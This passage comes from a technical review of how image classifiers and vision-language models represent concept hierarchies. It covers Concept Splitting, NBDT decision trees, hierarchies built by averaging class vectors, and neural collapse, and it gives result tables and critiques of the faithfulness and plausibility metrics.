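Each p is the probability that the sub-concept is present. This differs from the averaging claim because the weights change from image to image and don't have to sum to one. Suppose the vector for "onions" is (1, 0) and the vector for "carrots" is (0, 1). If an image almost certainly contains onions but not carrots, the parent's vector is close to (1, 0). If it almost certainly contains both, the parent's vector is close to (1, 1), which isn't between the vectors for "onions" and "carrots". The parent therefore has no fixed position, and its vector for an image with only onions can differ from its vector for an image with only carrots.

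The classifier also bases its estimate of the parent's probability partly on the probability of the most likely sub-concept. This assumes that the list of sub-concepts is complete, so that the parent can be present only if one of them is. If Concept Splitting finds no sub-concept for potatoes, this part of the calculation may give a low estimate for "vegetable" in an image that contains only potatoes.

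The original version finds only one level of sub-concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends it with a nested autoencoder, which gives each entry in the main dictionary its own smaller dictionary. Entries in the smaller dictionary can be active only if the main entry is. For example, "apple" could have "red apple" below it. The method allows any number of levels in principle, but the experiments used at most two.

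The multi-level classifier also drops the weighted sum. It joins the children's vectors end to end and passes them through a trained layer that reduces the result to the dimension of a single vector. The parent's vector still depends on the children's, but it no longer has to be near their average.

The table compares the two versions. The first two result columns show how well the classifiers detect sub-concepts on new images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last three columns give accuracy on the main task, starting with the ordinary concept embedding model.

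| Dataset | Sub-concepts, one level | Sub-concepts, multi-level | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, one level | Task accuracy, multi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.94 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Shapes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.84 | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.85 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Kitchens | 0.80 | 0.79 | 59% | 57% | 58% |

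On the kitchen images, the only dataset with labels for both levels, the multi-level version scored 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their variants. A comparison method that takes its concepts from a language model scored 0.75 to 0.78 on shapes, birds and animals, and found no usable sub-concepts in the digits or kitchens.

However, the scores include only discovered sub-concepts that closely matched a concept people had labelled. Hill and colleagues ignored any whose best match scored 0.7 or lower. The averages therefore measure how accurately the classifiers detect sub-concepts that make sense to people, but not how many of the discovered sub-concepts make sense. Correcting a discovered sub-concept could improve the model's predictions, but some corrections had no effect or made them worse.

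The results show that a concept's vectors can contain distinctions absent from its labels, perhaps because the main task requires them. For example, a model that adds two digits needs more information about each digit than its broad category. An ordinary vision-language model has no such task-specific training, so the results don't show how clearly its embeddings for "vehicle" divide into boats and trucks.

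Concept Splitting gives the user smaller concepts to inspect and correct, but it requires training the original classifier, then the autoencoders, then the new classifier. The sub-concepts also have no names, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one most strongly and decide whether they show onions, carrots or nothing that people have a word for.

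## What happens when hierarchies are built by averaging

Concept Splitting divides a broad concept into narrower ones, but most methods for extracting a hierarchy start with the narrowest classes and build broader ones by averaging. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, used averages to turn the last step of an image classifier into a decision tree, and Schwalbe and colleagues adapted the idea to vision-language models. In both cases, one can measure the accuracy lost to averaging by sorting images with the tree and counting how many more errors it makes than the original model.

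### A decision tree made from a classifier's weights

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier stores one weight vector per class. It computes the dot product of each vector with the image's embedding and picks the class with the highest score. Wan and colleagues used these vectors as the leaves of a tree, which they built by clustering from the bottom up. They set each parent's vector to the average of all the leaves below it, so every class under "animal" contributes equally to the vector for "animal".

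In what Wan and colleagues call hard inference, the tree classifies an image by moving at each node to the child whose vector has the highest dot product with the image's embedding. In soft inference, the tree turns the dot products at each node into probabilities, multiplies them along every path and picks the leaf with the highest product. A confident decision lower down can make up for an uncertain one near the root.

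The table gives the accuracy of hard inference for a network called ResNet18. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree, without retraining | Tree, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 74.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.1% | 39.6% | 61.6% |

The tree loses almost none of the network's accuracy with ten classes, but more than a third of it with 200. Soft inference without retraining recovers only part of the loss, reaching 61.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 45.5% on TinyImageNet.

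Wan and colleagues explain that standard training separates the classes but does nothing to separate their parents. They therefore built the tree from a trained network, kept it fixed, and trained the network again with an additional loss that penalises low probability along the correct path. They increased the weight of this loss during training because the class vectors mean little at the start. With soft inference, the retrained tree reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than the original network.

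Retraining also helped the parents generalize better. On 71 kinds of animal and vehicle absent from the training data, the tree chose the correct side 74.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the original network.

These results show that a network can learn to place parent concepts at the average of their children. They are weak evidence that networks do this without being trained to, because the relevant measure of that is accuracy before retraining. A network can also learn to fit a tree it didn't produce. When Wan and colleagues used WordNet's tree for CIFAR-100, accuracy after retraining was 74.1%, only three percentage points lower than with the network's own tree.

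### From class averages to a named tree

Schwalbe and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They begin with a vector for each leaf class, which can come from three sources:

- **Images.** The vector is the average embedding of the class's training images.
- **Text.** The vector is the average embedding of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a" followed by each WordNet synonym or by the WordNet definition.
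- **Both.** The vector is the mean of the image vector and the text vector.

They also tried descriptions of visual features written by the language model Llama 3, such as "whiskers" for a cat. Used alone, these did worse than the WordNet descriptions.

The clustering uses average linkage, which merges the two clusters with the smallest average cosine distance between their members. But the new parent's vector is the normalised mean of only its two children's vectors.

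Clustering and classification therefore use different averages. For leaf vectors of length one, the average cosine over all pairs between clusters A and B equals the dot product of the clusters' plain averages:

average of (a · b) = mean(A) · mean(B)

These averages weight every leaf equally, whereas the parent vectors used for classification weight the two children equally, even if one contains 50 leaves and the other only one.

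The procedure then names each parent by matching it to a WordNet entry. It classifies an image by traversing the tree, as in Wan and colleagues' hard inference but with cosine distance, so the user sees a path such as animal → mammal → cat instead of only "cat".

### How much accuracy the tree loses

Schwalbe and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA on four datasets, including CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Faithfulness is the tree's accuracy divided by the model's ordinary zero-shot accuracy. "With partial credit" is the average share of the correct path completed before the first wrong turn. The figures are averages over the models and the three kinds of leaf vector.

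| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot | Tree | Tree, with partial credit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 59% | 55% |
| CUB | 200 | 49% | 22% | 36% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 39% | 26% |

Over 273 runs, the tree's accuracy averaged 27.5 percentage points below zero-shot accuracy, or 10.9 points below with partial credit. The second figure understates the gap because only the tree gets partial credit. The tree gets most of the points for mistaking a cat for a dog, while a zero-shot classifier gets none for the same mistake. Partial credit is also why the tree appears to beat zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10.

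Faithfulness doesn't measure whether the tree and the model agree on individual images. If each were right on a different half of the images, faithfulness would still be 100%.

Schwalbe and colleagues had expected most errors to occur near the leaves, as when the tree confuses two kinds of dog, but they rejected this explanation because a large gap remained on the datasets with many classes. Their averages allow a more direct check. On ImageNet, the 18% of images that the tree classifies correctly contribute 18 points to the partial-credit score of 39. The other 82% contribute 21 points, so a misclassified image follows, on average, only about 26% of its correct path. The figure is 37% for CIFAR-100 and 18% for CUB. If every level were equally likely to cause an error, the ImageNet figure would be roughly a third, so the decisions near the root seem harder.

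Averaging over the kinds of leaf vector hides a large difference in faithfulness:

| Dataset | Image leaves | Both | Text leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 98% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 66% | 36% |
| CUB | 56% | 31% | 25% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 34% | 6% |

On ImageNet, accuracy with text leaves falls from 62.7% to 3.3%. The 26% average for ImageNet therefore combines a serious loss for image leaves with an almost total loss for text leaves.

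### What early stopping recovers

A tree can give a general answer when the specific one is uncertain. In Schwalbe and colleagues' early-stopping method, traversal ends at a parent if the image is too far from even the closest child. Each node's cut-off is set from the training images so that only about the least similar 1% would fall outside it. A photograph of a coach might then be labeled "vehicle" instead of being wrongly labeled a car or a boat.

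To measure the benefit of early stopping, they found the last correct node for each image, where ordinary traversal leaves the correct path, and measured the normalised tree distance from that node to the answer. For image leaves, early stopping reduced this distance from 0.227 to 0.178 on ImageNet and from 0.199 to 0.170 on CUB. The distance barely changed on CIFAR-100 (0.198 to 0.190) and rose slightly on CIFAR-10 (0.060 to 0.069).

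A short distance doesn't always mean the answer is useful. On CUB with text leaves, the distance is 0.049 without early stopping and 0.014 with it, although the tree identifies only 1% of the birds. If the first branch taken from the root is wrong, the root is the last correct node, so any answer close to the root scores well even though it gives almost no information about the image.

The benefit also disappears when one measures distance in SUMO, an independent ontology that people wrote by hand. On ImageNet, the average distance from the answer to the true class was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.3 with early stopping and 4.2 without it. Neither difference was significant. Early stopping avoids some wrong guesses, but the parents it returns are no closer to the true class in SUMO.

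### A group's average can lose to its best member

Part of the loss comes from averaging itself. Wan and colleagues note that the dot product of an image with the average of several class vectors is the average of its dot products with each of them. Their tree therefore picks the group with the highest average score at each node, while the original network picks the class with the highest individual score.

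Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 10 for "truck", 1 for "boat", and 6 each for "horse" and "deer". The network classifies it correctly as a truck. But the average score is 5.5 for the vehicles and 6 for the animals, so the tree selects the animal branch, and no later step can reverse that choice. The larger and more varied the group, the less one high score affects its average. This would explain why so many errors occur near the root, where the groups are largest.

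Rescaling the parents to length one divides each average by its length. This adds the bias already seen for embeddings in a narrow cone, where the average of a varied group has a higher cosine with everything.

This bias matters most for text leaves, because a photograph's cosines with different class names are close together. Suppose a photograph of a truck has a cosine of 0.28 with "truck" and 0.21 with each of 16 other names, and any two names have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Zero-shot classification picks "truck" easily. If the 16 names merge evenly in pairs, their plain average has a length of 0.73, so the photograph's cosine with the rescaled parent is 0.21 / 0.73 ≈ 0.29. This exceeds its cosine with "truck", so a node that compares "truck" with the group of 16 sends the photograph to the group.

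This bias can be larger with image leaves. If the photograph had a cosine of 0.8 with the average truck image and 0.5 with each of the others, the parent would get about 0.69, and "truck" would still score highest.

Rescaling could be one reason text leaves do so badly on ImageNet, though Schwalbe and colleagues didn't test this. A simple test would be to compare images with the plain averages, or to subtract the vector that all class names share before building the tree.

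### Deep trees and unequal weights

The extracted trees are much deeper than they need to be. A balanced binary tree with 1,000 leaves has ten levels, but the deepest leaf in an ImageNet tree was on average 51 levels down.

| Dataset | Classes | Depth of a balanced tree | Average maximum depth of the extracted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7 | 20.7 |
| CUB | 200 | 8 | 25.0 |
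| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | 51 |

An image can be sent down the wrong branch at every level, so the chance of an error grows with depth. If each decision were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, an image would reach the correct leaf 90% of the time after ten decisions but only 60% of the time after 51. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, because 51 is the depth of the deepest leaf and most leaves are shallower.

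Depth also distorts the parents, because Schwalbe and colleagues' published algorithm weights the two children equally, however many leaves each contains. Suppose a tree merges two leaves, then adds nine more one at a time. After ten mergers, the last leaf has half the weight in the top parent, and each of the first two has 1/1,024. Averaging all 11 leaves directly would give each a weight of 1/11.

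Rescaling slows this decline a little. At each level, a leaf's weight relative to the next vector added is multiplied by 0.53 if the merged vectors have a cosine of 0.8, and by 0.71 if they are perpendicular. In a balanced tree, repeated halving doesn't favor any leaf, because all leaves are at the same depth and lose weight at the same rate.

Unequal weights can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues gave every leaf equal weight, and their tree still kept only 76% of the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 62% on TinyImageNet without retraining. These are different networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the halving hurts performance in a vision-language model. Recomputing the parents of the same trees with equal weights would measure that effect.

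### Groups of different widths

Tree traversal sends an image to the nearest parent without considering how widely each parent's examples are spread. Suppose embeddings had one dimension and each parent's examples were normally distributed, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the second with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. A point at 3.5 would be nearer to the second parent's mean but 3.8 times as likely under the first parent's distribution.

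The nearest-parent rule puts the boundary at 3, which assigns 16% of the wide parent's examples to the wrong parent but only 0.1% of the narrow parent's. Moving the boundary to 4 would change these error rates to 9% for the wide parent and 2% for the narrow one, which means fewer errors in total if the two groups are equally common.

Unbalanced trees often produce such pairs because they join a single class to a group of many. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest unequal widths and scattered, overlapping or multi-cluster concepts as possible causes, but they didn't measure any of these or test whether correcting for them would help.

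They tested the effect of the number of classes, the model and the type of leaf vector. The effect of the number of classes is large, but the four datasets also differ in other ways, such as how similar the classes are. Building trees from random subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would separate the effect of the number of classes from these other differences. They reported the depth of the trees but didn't vary it while keeping the classes the same.

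A poor tree built by averaging is weak evidence that a model has no hierarchy. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used distance from a root instead of averages and found that CLIP orders captions by generality quite well.

### Image trees and text trees

According to Schwalbe and colleagues, image encoders distinguish classes better than text encoders. Image leaves had an average zero-shot accuracy of 74%, compared with 52% for text leaves. They also found that text encoders produce hierarchies that agree better with human ones.

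But this comparison also depends on the type of leaf. With image leaves, "zero-shot" classification compares each test image with the average of labelled training images from the same dataset. With text leaves, it uses only descriptions and must compare vectors across the modality gap. The difference is clearest on CUB, where accuracy is 75.4% with image leaves and 4.4% with text leaves.

Schwalbe and colleagues scored the trees' agreement with human hierarchies, or plausibility, from 0 to 1, using the ontologies SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago as standards. Text leaves scored only slightly higher on average, by 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.032, and they did not score higher on every dataset. With Yago as the standard, they did better on CIFAR-100 (0.757 against 0.713) and ImageNet (0.795 against 0.775), but worse on CUB (0.824 against 0.871).

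A model's image tree and text tree differ a great deal. Schwalbe and colleagues counted the deletions, insertions and renamings needed to turn one into the other, then divided by the number needed to delete one tree and build the other from scratch. The averages for the 13 models ranged from 0.56 to 0.65. Two random trees with 1,000 leaves score about 0.54, so by this measure a model's two trees are no more alike than random ones.

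### What the plausibility score measures

The score for agreement with an ontology depends only on how the tree groups the leaves. As Schwalbe and colleagues define it, each parent in the tree corresponds to the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the leaves below it. For a cluster of "cat" and "dog", this might be "carnivore". The score for a link from a parent to a child is then

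min(1, 2 / number of steps between their concepts in the ontology),

or 0 if no downward path connects them. The score for the whole tree is the average over all links. The vectors of the parents play no part in it, so a high score doesn't support the averaging claim.

The definition is also lenient. Suppose a tree first splits ten classes into two groups, each a mixture of animals and vehicles. The most specific concept that covers each group is something like "physical object", which is also the concept for the root. Each link therefore spans zero steps and gets a full score. The tree loses points only lower down, where a link jumps from "physical object" to "cat".

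If every concept in an ontology has a single parent, this definition can never give a score of 0, because the concept that covers a larger group is always the same as or above the concept that covers a smaller group within it. Yet Schwalbe and colleagues give the link from "canine" to "equine" as an example of a score of 0. That makes sense only if the score uses the names that the procedure assigned to the parents, so the formula and the example seem to describe different measures.

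### Whether accuracy and plausibility conflict

Schwalbe and colleagues report "a persistent trade-off" between zero-shot accuracy and plausibility. Across 156 experiments, the correlation between the two was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc, so one measure accounts for 21%, 9% and 5% of the variation in the other. With an alternative plausibility score, the correlation for Yago was positive (0.39).

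The experiments combine 13 models, four datasets and three kinds of leaf vector, so the negative correlation between accuracy and plausibility could come from differences between the datasets. Every class in CUB is a bird, so if an ontology contains few groups of birds, "bird" is the most specific concept for almost any cluster, and nearly every tree gets a high score. CUB has SUMO scores of 0.97 to 0.98 and an average zero-shot accuracy of 49%, while CIFAR-10 has scores of 0.80 to 0.82 and an average accuracy of 87%. This difference alone produces a negative correlation, even if more accurate models don't have less plausible trees.

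Comparisons between models, by contrast, show no sign of a trade-off. Across the 13 models, the correlation between average accuracy and average plausibility is about 0.47 for Yago, 0.36 for SUMO and 0.01 for OpenCyc, though with so few models none of these differs reliably from zero.

In two earlier comparisons, the more accurate network produced the more plausible hierarchy. Wan and colleagues found that the hierarchy from a network with 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while the one from a network with 93.6% accuracy grouped airplanes with cats and frogs. Keser and colleagues got a more plausible tree from a version of CLIP with 92% accuracy than from one with 46%, but they also used better prompts for the more accurate version. Each comparison involves just two networks, so neither establishes a general rule.

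Schwalbe and colleagues also tried to make the hierarchies more plausible. They computed new positions for the image embeddings that better matched a target tree, then trained a small network to move the embeddings there. On CIFAR-10, moving four models' embeddings toward the closest valid SUMO trees reduced the distance to those trees by 11% to 29%. Accuracy when classifying images by the nearest class average fell by about 12 percentage points.

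Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from moving the embeddings at all, rather than from a conflict between accuracy and plausibility. In another experiment, the target was the model's own tree with two randomly chosen classes swapped, such as "automobile" and "frog". Accuracy fell by about 11 points, although the new tree was no more plausible than the original.

### When all classes are equally far apart

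Neural collapse shows how a classifier could be accurate without having a hierarchy. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) introduced the phenomenon, studying classifiers that continue training long after they fit their training images. The embeddings of each class's training images contract toward their average, and the averages for different classes move as far apart as possible. The class weights in the last layer come to point in the same directions as these averages.

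*Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that, after subtracting the overall average, all the class averages end up with the same length, and the cosine between any two of the C averages is −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for 1,000. The class with the highest score is then also the class with the nearest average, a property that *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) includes in its definition of neural collapse.

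After complete collapse, "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". Every possible merger is tied, so the clustering produces an arbitrary tree. Each parent is still the average of its children, but it no longer represents anything they share more with each other than with other classes.

Tree traversal could nevertheless be perfectly accurate for images at their class average. Let w be the weight of the image's own class in its group's plain average, with all the weights in a group adding up to one. With class vectors of length one, the image's dot product is

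- w − (1 − w) / (C − 1) with its own group, and
- −1 / (C − 1) with any other group.

The difference is w · C / (C − 1), which is always positive, so the tree takes the correct branch every time and would have 100% faithfulness even if its hierarchy were meaningless.

The formula also shows that the margin shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and 500 on each side of the root, w is 1/500 and the margin is only 0.002. In a lopsided tree that halves a leaf's weight at each level, the margin shrinks much faster. Real images scatter around their class average, so many would cross such a narrow margin.

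Neural collapse probably does not explain the results for vision-language models. *Space Alignment Matters* (2025) describes it for the last phase of training on balanced datasets, where each class has the same number of examples. CLIP learns from internet captions, with no fixed set of classes. Partial collapse also does not necessarily destroy the tree. If the cosine is −0.10 between "cat" and "dog" and −0.12 between "cat" and "truck", the clustering still merges "cat" with "dog" first, because it depends only on which distance is smaller.

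Wan and colleagues' networks are closer to the setting in which collapse occurs, because they were trained on balanced sets of labelled images. Even so, the more accurate of the two networks had the more sensible tree. Collapse shows that a network can be accurate without a hierarchy, but there is little evidence that collapse has removed the hierarchy from the models in these studies.

### Naming an average across the image–text gap

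When the leaves come from images, naming the parents means comparing image vectors with the text vectors of WordNet entries. Keser and colleagues had warned that training doesn't guarantee a good match between image and text vectors. Because of the modality gap, every entry is far from every parent, so the choice of name depends on small differences between large distances. An entry that lies closer to the image region than the others could match many parents equally well.

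Using text leaves avoids this problem, but those trees classify images much less accurately. Using both image and text leaves puts the parents between the image and text regions. That may make the parents easier to name, but the model's image and text embeddings don't lie there.

The shape of the tree also makes naming harder. A binary tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 parents, and the procedure gives each one a different name. ImageNet's classes span only about 14 levels in WordNet, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tree, so a chain of 50 extracted parents has far more nodes than useful names. Some parents must therefore get names that fit badly, even if their vectors are well placed.

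Wan and colleagues avoid the gap by naming each parent without using its vector. They choose the most specific WordNet concept that covers all the leaves below the parent, such as "mammal" for "dog" and "cat". The name is always true of the leaves, but it can fail to reflect why the network grouped them. A network may group pencils with wires because both are cylindrical, or fish with boats because both appear in water, but WordNet's noun hierarchy doesn't group either pair on that basis. Schwalbe and colleagues include adjectives among their candidate names, which could help in such cases.

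A node's name is also a hypothesis that researchers can test with new classes. Wan and colleagues took images of animals and vehicles that the network wasn't trained on and passed them through the node they had labelled "animal or vehicle", and 80% to 95% went to the expected side. Teddy bears mostly went to the animal side. But 88% of seashore photographs went to the vehicle side, mostly to "ship", although they showed no vehicles. The network was relying partly on the water, so "vehicle" was only an approximate name for what that parent represented.
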